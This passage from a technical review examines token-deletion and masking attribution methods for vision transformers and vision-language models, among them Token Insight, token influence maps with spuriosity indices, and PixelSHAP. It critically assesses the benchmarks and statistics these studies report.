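Here $p_c$ is the share of intact images that the model assigns label $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after removal. If a model labels 50% of scans "healthy" when they are intact and 90% after removal, the bias is 0.37.

On one set of medical images, the bias was 0.170 with black patches, 0.150 with patches hidden from attention, and 0.097 with patches in the average color. Hiding tokens reduced the bias only slightly, and less than a well-chosen filler did. Part of the bias may be legitimate, because a scan should look healthier when its tumor is hidden, but that would apply equally to all three methods, so it can't explain why hiding tokens did worse than the average color. Jain and colleagues' good results on ordinary photographs may therefore not carry over to every model and dataset.

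Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear formula to its output logits. They fit the formula so that predictions on damaged images match those on the intact ones. This lowered the bias on the same images to 0.009. The formula doesn't depend on which patch is missing, so it can correct a general bias toward "healthy" but not an error that occurs only when a particular patch is missing.

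Redundancy affects an ordinary leave-one-out score much more than the unfamiliar input length does, since the model still receives 196 of its usual 197 tokens. A single patch covers half a percent of the image, and its neighbors usually show more of the same fur, sky or metal. DeiT-B lost only six percentage points of accuracy without half of its patches, so removing one will rarely change the output much. A map of single-token scores can therefore be close to zero everywhere, even over the object that determines the label.

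Removing a three-by-three block of neighboring tokens can hide a whole eye or wheel. The block can take 144 positions on the grid, so testing them all needs fewer passes than removing every token separately. But the researcher has to choose a block size, just as Zeiler and Fergus had to choose the size of their square. The shape of a large hole can also carry information. If someone removes exactly the tokens that cover a dog, the missing positions trace the dog's outline, which the model could in principle use.

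### Designs that don't allow simple removal

Deleting a token works in a plain ViT, including DeiT, because the model doesn't need a complete grid after the first step. Many newer designs need the grid in later steps too. Swin computes attention inside square windows and later merges neighboring tokens, so a missing token leaves a gap in the merging step. The Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) shrinks the grid of keys and values before computing attention. MobileViT mixes convolutions with attention, so it needs a filler for the same reason as ResNet-50. Rewriting these models to skip missing positions is possible, but it requires deciding what each merging or convolution step should do at a gap.

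In some models with removable tokens, information about each image region is spread across several tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also describe a hybrid ViT that takes its tokens from the output of a convolutional network. The convolutions have already mixed information from the surrounding image into each token, so deleting one leaves traces of its region in the others.

### Perturbation methods in 2026

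A researcher who wants one method for all these designs has to mask pixels. *Does Explainability Transfer* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight vision models, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Three of the methods mask parts of the image: occlusion, LIME, and RISE, which averages the results of thousands of random masks. The study didn't test token removal.

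The table shows how often a map's highest point fell inside a box around the labeled object. A random point would do so about 61% of the time. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the network's final feature maps:

| Model | Occlusion | RISE | LIME | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
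| ViT-B/16 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Swin-B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| MobileViT | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

The ranking of the methods varied widely between models, with an average rank correlation of only 0.35. Grad-CAM did best on five of the eight models but fell below chance on one EfficientViT model, which replaces softmax attention with a simpler linear version. The three masking methods never fell below chance, probably because they use only the model's inputs and outputs and so don't depend on its internal design.

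Nishankar and colleagues conclude that masking methods take far more time for little practical gain. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image and RISE took 0.67, compared with 0.02 for SmoothGrad. But the box test measures plausibility, since a map can score well by pointing at the object even if the model relied on the background. The test is also easy to pass, because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average.

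The benchmark's two faithfulness tests gave less clear results. One couldn't distinguish the methods. The other removes pixels in order of their scores and checks whether the output falls accordingly. On ViT-B/16, RISE scored 0.089 and occlusion 0.079, while the next-best method scored 0.025. But occlusion scored −0.045 on Swin-B, and across all eight models the differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every score before testing, which made leave-one-out rankings do much worse in Madsen and colleagues' tests on text.

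In a plain ViT, leave-one-out can also take much less time than the 11 seconds. Jain and colleagues report that ViT-S processes a batch of 128 images in 0.041 seconds. At a similar speed, removing each of the 196 tokens in turn would take well under a second.

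## Testing what a vision transformer relies on

A vision transformer can label a photograph correctly by relying on something other than the labeled object, as it might if it recognized a hockey puck from the players around it. Researchers at Ghent University have used token deletion to look for such cases. Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak (2025), in *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models*, present Token Insight, a method that deletes image tokens one after another until the model's prediction changes. They trace the idea to work by Madsen and colleagues on language models fine-tuned with masked tokens, and to *IA-RED²*, by Pan, Panda and colleagues (2021).

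### Learning which image tokens to drop

IA-RED² is mainly a way to make vision transformers faster. Attention compares every token with every other, so dropping background tokens saves a lot of computation. Pan and colleagues divided a 12-layer transformer into three groups of four layers and put a small scoring network in front of each group. Each network scores the tokens between 0 and 1, and any token below 0.5 is dropped for the rest of the run.

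They trained the scoring networks by reinforcement learning. If a network keeps $n$ of the $N$ patches, its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (n/N)^2 & \text{if the label is correct} \\ -\tau & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is the penalty for a mistake. A correct answer earns 0.75 with half of the patches and 0.94 with a quarter of them.

On ImageNet, this raised the speed of DeiT-S from about 930 to 1,360 images per second and lowered its accuracy from 79.8% to 79.1%. Dropping 30% of the patches at random gave the same speed and an accuracy of 78.4%, so choosing the patches carefully gained only 0.7 percentage points. On videos, random dropping did slightly better than the learned scores.

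Pan and colleagues also displayed the scores as heatmaps. When they used the heatmaps to outline objects, 70.4% of the pixels were correct, compared with 67.9% for raw attention. This test measures plausibility, because it compares the heatmap with the object rather than with the model's behavior. The scores predict which tokens the model can do without, but IA-RED² never deletes a single token to measure the effect.

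### Token Insight

Token Insight does measure those effects. It starts from an image that the model classifies correctly:

1. Delete each remaining patch token in turn, and record the model's confidence in the correct label. The classification token always stays.
2. Permanently delete the token whose removal lowered the confidence most.
3. Repeat both steps until the model's label changes.

This is the greedy removal described earlier for words, with a stopping rule. Madsen and colleagues recompute the scores after every masking step until no tokens are left, and IA-RED² drops tokens at three stages, so Kang and colleagues are wrong to write that these two earlier approaches "stop after a single iteration".

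The first round takes 196 forward passes, the next takes 195, and so on. Deleting $r$ tokens therefore takes

$$196r - \frac{r(r-1)}{2}$$

passes, plus one for the intact image. That is 1,915 passes for ten tokens, 8,575 for 50, and 19,306 if the label never changes and the search deletes everything. Kang and colleagues suggest that future versions could reuse information from earlier rounds instead of testing every token again.

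They tried the method on colonoscopy images, in which the task is to detect polyps. The dataset has 9,500 images from 1,600 patients, and 1,400 of the images show a polyp. Many polyps are visible only in a corner. Kang and colleagues trained four copies of ViT-B/16, the 16-by-16-patch model described earlier, which differed in their pretraining:

- **Scratch** had no pretraining.
- **Supervised** had learned to classify labeled ImageNet photographs.
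- **DINO** had learned from ImageNet without labels, by training one network to match the outputs of another.
- **MAE**, also trained without labels, had learned to reconstruct missing parts of images.

The three pretrained models reached about 99% accuracy on the polyp task, and the model trained from scratch reached 95.3%. In one example, the confidence that an image showed a polyp fell from 0.99 to 0.44 as the search deleted tokens. In all four models, confidence fell slowly at first and then steeply. One would expect this if other tokens still held similar information after the first deletions.

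### Fewer deletions or fewer tokens?

The supervised and DINO models changed their answers after fewer deletions than the MAE and scratch models. The paper contradicts itself about what this means. It first concludes that the supervised and DINO models "rely on more tokens". In the next paragraph, it reports that single tokens have more influence in these models, and describes one model that "heavily relies on fewer tokens" while another uses a broader area.

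The number of deletions can't show which reading is correct, because it measures how easily a model loses its answer rather than how many tokens it uses. The later reading seems more natural, since a model that uses only a few tokens should fail once they are gone, but a model that needs 30 tokens to be present together could also change its answer after losing one of them. In the earlier example, the both-words classifier changes its answer after one deletion and the either-word classifier needs two, although both depend on exactly two words. The larger effects of single tokens don't show which reading is correct either, because each word in the both-words classifier also has a large score.

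Pretraining could also affect how well a model tolerates missing tokens in general. MAE was pretrained on images with missing parts, which may explain why it tolerated more deletions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained from scratch had no such training. Kang and colleagues report no comparison with random deletions, which would have helped separate general tolerance from reliance on particular tokens.

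In most of the images Kang and colleagues show, the critical tokens covered the polyp. In some images, especially with the MAE and scratch models, the search also picked tokens with no medical relevance. The researchers take this as a sign of shortcut learning, in which a model uses a clue that happens to accompany the right answer. However, the search itself could produce the same pattern. A polyp covers a limited number of tokens, and once those are deleted, any further deletions must fall outside it. The MAE and scratch models needed more deletions, so more of their deleted tokens would fall outside the polyp even if the models had originally relied on it.

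### Token influence maps

In a follow-up study, *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by starting every deletion from the full image. They delete each of the 196 tokens once and arrange the leave-one-out scores as a heatmap, which they call a token influence map. They use it to look for spurious correlations, which are patterns that accompany a label in the data without being part of what the label describes.

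The 2025 version scores a token by the absolute change in the model's confidence in the correct label when the token is deleted. Suppose a photograph labeled "dog" also shows a cat, and deleting the cat makes the model more confident about the dog. The cat would count as an influential token, although the model gave the right answer in spite of it. The version published in April 2026, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, subtracts the new confidence from the original, so the cat's score is negative.

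The 2026 version also describes the score as the first-order part of the Shapley value, without interactions between tokens. But a leave-one-out score includes every interaction between the deleted token and the others, as the earlier formula for sets of words showed.

### Two indices of spurious reliance

To check thousands of maps automatically, Kang and colleagues compare them with bounding boxes, the rectangles that ImageNet's annotators drew around the labeled objects. Let $B_{\text{in}}$ be the set of tokens inside the box, $B_{\text{out}}$ the set outside it, and $z_i$ the influence of token $i$. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) divides the mean influence outside the box by the mean influence inside it. The Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) does the same with the largest influence on each side:

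$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean of } z_i \text{ over } B_{\text{out}}}{\text{mean of } z_i \text{ over } B_{\text{in}}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max \text{ of } z_i \text{ over } B_{\text{out}}}{\max \text{ of } z_i \text{ over } B_{\text{in}}}$$

Kang and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign of a possible spurious correlation. Here is an invented image of a dog with six tokens:

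| Token | Position | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Inside the box | 0.20 |
| Body | Inside the box | 0.10 |
| Watermark | Outside | 0.30 |
| Grass | Outside | 0.03 |
| Fence | Outside | 0.02 |
| Sky | Outside | 0.01 |

The tokens outside the box have an average influence of 0.09 and those inside average 0.15, so the average index is 0.6. The maximum index is 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. Only the maximum index detects the watermark, because the other background tokens lower the average. Kang and colleagues found real cases like this in ImageNet, where the tokens under a watermark were among the most influential and the maximum index was high.

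### Results on ImageNet

Kang and colleagues applied the indices to the roughly 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, using supervised, DINO and MAE versions of ViT-B/16. They left out 11,221 images whose boxes covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens, since almost nothing lay outside the box. All three models classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one model got the other 12,458 wrong. The table gives the mean maximum index for both groups:

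| Tokens in box | Supervised, all correct | DINO, all correct | MAE, all correct | Supervised, some wrong | DINO, some wrong | MAE, some wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 1–40 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 81–120 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

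The most reliable result is the difference between DINO and the other two models on the images that all three classified correctly. DINO's maximum index was lower for every box size, and its average index was 0.33, compared with 0.54 for the supervised model and 0.61 for MAE. All three models saw the same photographs with the same boxes, so badly drawn boxes can't easily explain the gap. Training therefore seems to affect how much a model uses the background, even with the same architecture. Kang and colleagues suggest that DINO's way of training one network to match another passes on mostly robust features, but they have not tested this explanation.

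Kang and colleagues also conclude that correctly classified images generally have lower scores, but the figures only partly support this. For boxes of more than 80 tokens, the supervised and MAE models had a higher maximum index on the images that all the models got right. The average index doesn't support the conclusion for these two models either. MAE's average was 0.61 on the correctly classified images, but between 0.46 and 0.53 in every group of misclassified images when these were grouped by the model's confidence.

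### The effect of box size

A small box raises the maximum index even if the model doesn't rely especially on the background. Suppose the 196 scores were random numbers unrelated to the image. Any token would then be equally likely to have the largest score. With a box of 20 tokens, the other 176 lie outside it, so the maximum index would exceed 1 in 90% of images, compared with only 29% for a box of 140 tokens. The real scores aren't random, but the same effect probably contributes to the steady fall from small boxes to large ones in the table.

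The supervised model's average index rose from 0.37 for the smallest boxes to 0.64 for the largest, although Kang and colleagues describe this index as consistent across box sizes. The index probably rose because large boxes contain many tokens with little influence, which lower the average inside the box. Kang and colleagues consider the maximum index more sensitive for small objects. For large objects, the 2025 version recommends the average index in one section and the maximum index in another.

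The classes with the highest scores illustrate the problem with small boxes. Among the correctly classified images, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest mean maximum indices for all three models, between 2.56 and 4.99. A model may well recognize a ping-pong ball from the table and the players, but the ball may fill only one token, and with the other 195 outside the box, a high index would be likely anyway.

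Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring images and found that many had problems with their labels or boxes. One photograph of rapeseed had a box around a few plants, while another had a box around the entire field. Images in the "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" classes looked nearly identical, but the box covered one key in the first class and the keyboard in the second. A model that uses the rest of the keyboard to find a space bar gets a high index, but many people wouldn't call that a spurious correlation. In sports photographs, the models often relied on the people, which fits the usual meaning of "spurious correlation" much better.

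### Unstable ratios

Both indices divide by a number that can be close to zero. If deleting the dog's body in the earlier example had raised the model's confidence by 0.19, its signed score would be −0.19 and the average inside the box would fall to 0.005. The average index would rise from 0.6 to 18. With a score of −0.21, it would be −18. Absolute scores avoid negative ratios, but they count the cat in the dog photograph as evidence for "dog".

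A ratio also doesn't show how large the effects are. If the most influential token outside the box scores 0.003 and the most influential one inside scores 0.001, the maximum index is 3, although no deletion changed the model's confidence by more than 0.3 percentage points. Such small scores are probably common. On the images that all the models got right, deleting the most influential token changed confidence by only 0.06 on average for the supervised model, 0.05 for DINO and 0.03 for MAE.

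Extreme ratios can distort an average. For DINO and the smallest boxes, the maximum index had a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 1.44, which suggests that a few images had very high values. The problem is worse for single classes, since the validation set has only about 50 images of each. If a class has ten misclassified images, nine with an index of 0.8 and one with an index of 60, its mean is 6.7. The misclassified "cockatoo" images had a mean of more than 7 for both DINO and MAE, possibly because of a few extreme values. A median, or the plain difference between the largest scores outside and inside the box, would be less sensitive to such values.

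### Checks and limits

In one of several checks, Kang and colleagues masked the tokens ranked most important by the influence map or by Grad-CAM. Masking the top 20 lowered the supervised model's confidence by 0.20 with the influence map and by 0.11 with Grad-CAM. The influence map also produced the larger drop for the other two models. But this test favors the influence map, which is itself made by removing tokens.

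In another check, they added noise instead of deleting tokens. They took 4,375 images from 20 classes for which people had marked the relevant features, added noise either to those features or to everything else, and compared how much confidence fell in each case. This gave a second index, which was on the same side of 1 as the token index for 60% to 80% of the images. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated indices would still agree on 68% of images if each were at most 1 for 80% of them.

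Bounding boxes include background in their corners, so Kang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12,419 images with segmentation masks, which follow the outline of the object. The maximum index rose slightly and the average index fell. A tight outline can exclude an influential token at the object's edge, which lowers the maximum inside and may raise the maximum outside. It also excludes uninformative background, which raises the average inside. Only the annotations had changed, so indices based on boxes aren't directly comparable with indices based on masks.

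Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes much more computation than most alternatives and needs annotated images. They also note that nobody has validated the indices against a set of known spurious correlations, because labels for such correlations are rarely available at scale. One could run a smaller test by adding an artificial watermark to the training images of one class, then checking whether the indices detect the model's reliance on it.

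To save computation, they tried computing the indices from the classification token's attention in the last layer, which takes a single forward pass. On the correctly classified images, the average index from attention correlated with the one from token deletion at 0.81 for DINO, but only 0.23 for the supervised model and 0.33 for MAE. They advise against replacing deletion with attention.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) ranks the patches of a supervised ViT-B/16 by how strongly their features match the classification token. The highest-ranked patches lie mostly in the background. Masking more than half of all patches, starting with the highest-ranked, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it by about one percentage point. The model therefore doesn't need most of the background, although a heatmap of these match scores would suggest that it does.

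Kang and colleagues also applied the indices to mammograms. They fine-tuned three pretrained vision transformers to detect breast masses and used the breast area in place of a bounding box. In the low-scoring examples, the influential tokens covered breast tissue, while in the high-scoring ones they lay outside the breast, for example over fat tissue in the chest. Kang and colleagues show only selected images and don't report how often the models relied on the wrong area.

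### Keeping a small part of the image

Deleting a single token often changes the output very little, so a newer method removes most of the image at once. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) keeps a random selection of about 10% of the patch tokens, runs the model on those alone, and repeats this 1,000 times. It then uses the results to compute each token's impact on the original prediction. The kept tokens form solid square blocks, because scattered tokens generally change the prediction too little.

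The 1,000 runs take less computation than a full set of leave-one-out scores because each run processes only about 20 patch tokens. The total is about 20,000 tokens, compared with about 38,000. The results describe what a token contributes when most of the image is missing, which can differ greatly from its effect in the complete photograph. The inputs also resemble the model's training images much less than a photograph missing one patch does.

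### Scoring objects with PixelSHAP

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in free text, so there is no single label whose confidence one could track. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, adapts TokenSHAP, the prompt-scoring method he developed with Horovicz, to this case. PixelSHAP scores whole objects and needs only the model's text output:

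1. A detection model finds the objects in the image, and a segmentation model traces their outlines.
2. PixelSHAP masks each object in turn and asks the vision-language model the same question again.
3. It masks a random sample of object combinations and repeats the question for each.
4. It converts the answers into embeddings, measures how similar each is to the original answer, and estimates a Shapley value for every object.

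Masking one object at a time takes eight runs for an image with eight objects, although the objects have 256 possible combinations. Goldshmidt reports that the number of runs is usually only slightly larger than the number of objects, so the results depend mostly on leave-one-out measurements. He justifies this with a 92% correlation between single removals and exact Shapley values, but that figure comes from TokenSHAP, which scores text.

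PixelSHAP masks objects instead of deleting their tokens, because commercial models accept only complete images. A mask that follows an object's outline leaves a silhouette, from which the model may still recognize the object. A rectangular mask hides the silhouette but can also cover parts of neighboring objects. Goldshmidt's solution is a rectangular mask that leaves neighboring objects visible.

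To test the method, he gave GPT-4o photographs from COCO, a dataset with labeled objects, and had it write a question about each one and name the object needed to answer it. The table shows how often PixelSHAP gave that object the highest score:

| Model | Outline | Rectangle | Rectangle with neighbors visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
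| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% |

Always choosing the object nearest the center was right 37.5% of the time, and always choosing the largest object was right 22.7%. Goldshmidt's preferred mask improved on choosing the central object by 23 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and Gemini, but by only 12 points for LLaVA and 15 for Llama. He reports the gain as 23 to 30 points across models.

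He also measured how much the answer changed after masking the top-ranked object, which is closer to measuring faithfulness. Choosing the largest object scored 23.7, better than PixelSHAP's 21.4 for LLaVA with the preferred mask. Masking a large object hides more of the picture, so this comparison is somewhat unfair to PixelSHAP. The same effect helps explain why plain rectangles produced the largest changes for every model, even though they were usually the worst at finding the right object.

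The main test measures plausibility, since GPT-4o chose the correct object based on the question, not on how each model reached its answer. If LLaVA were asked about the color of a surfboard and guessed from the surfer's clothes, a faithful explanation would highlight the surfer and fail the test. Goldshmidt concludes from the higher scores of GPT-4o and Gemini that more advanced models focus more precisely on the relevant objects. This may be right, but the method could also work less well on the other two models, for instance if their answers vary more when an irrelevant object disappears.

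Redundancy is also a problem for objects. Goldshmidt introduces PixelSHAP with a picture of several pedestrians, captioned "A pedestrian is crossing the street", and asks which pedestrian the model's caption refers to. If two of them are crossing, masking either one leaves the caption true, so both can get low scores from single masks. Masking both together would show that they matter, but PixelSHAP tests only some combinations and may miss this one.

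PixelSHAP also can't score anything that the detection model misses. Goldshmidt treats the detector as a configuration choice and suggests specialized ones for traffic scenes or medical images. But a detector for cars and pedestrians will not usually mark a watermark, a patch of sky or the texture of a road as an object. If the model's answer depends on one of these, PixelSHAP will still rank the cars and pedestrians, and nothing in the ranking will show that the real cause is missing.
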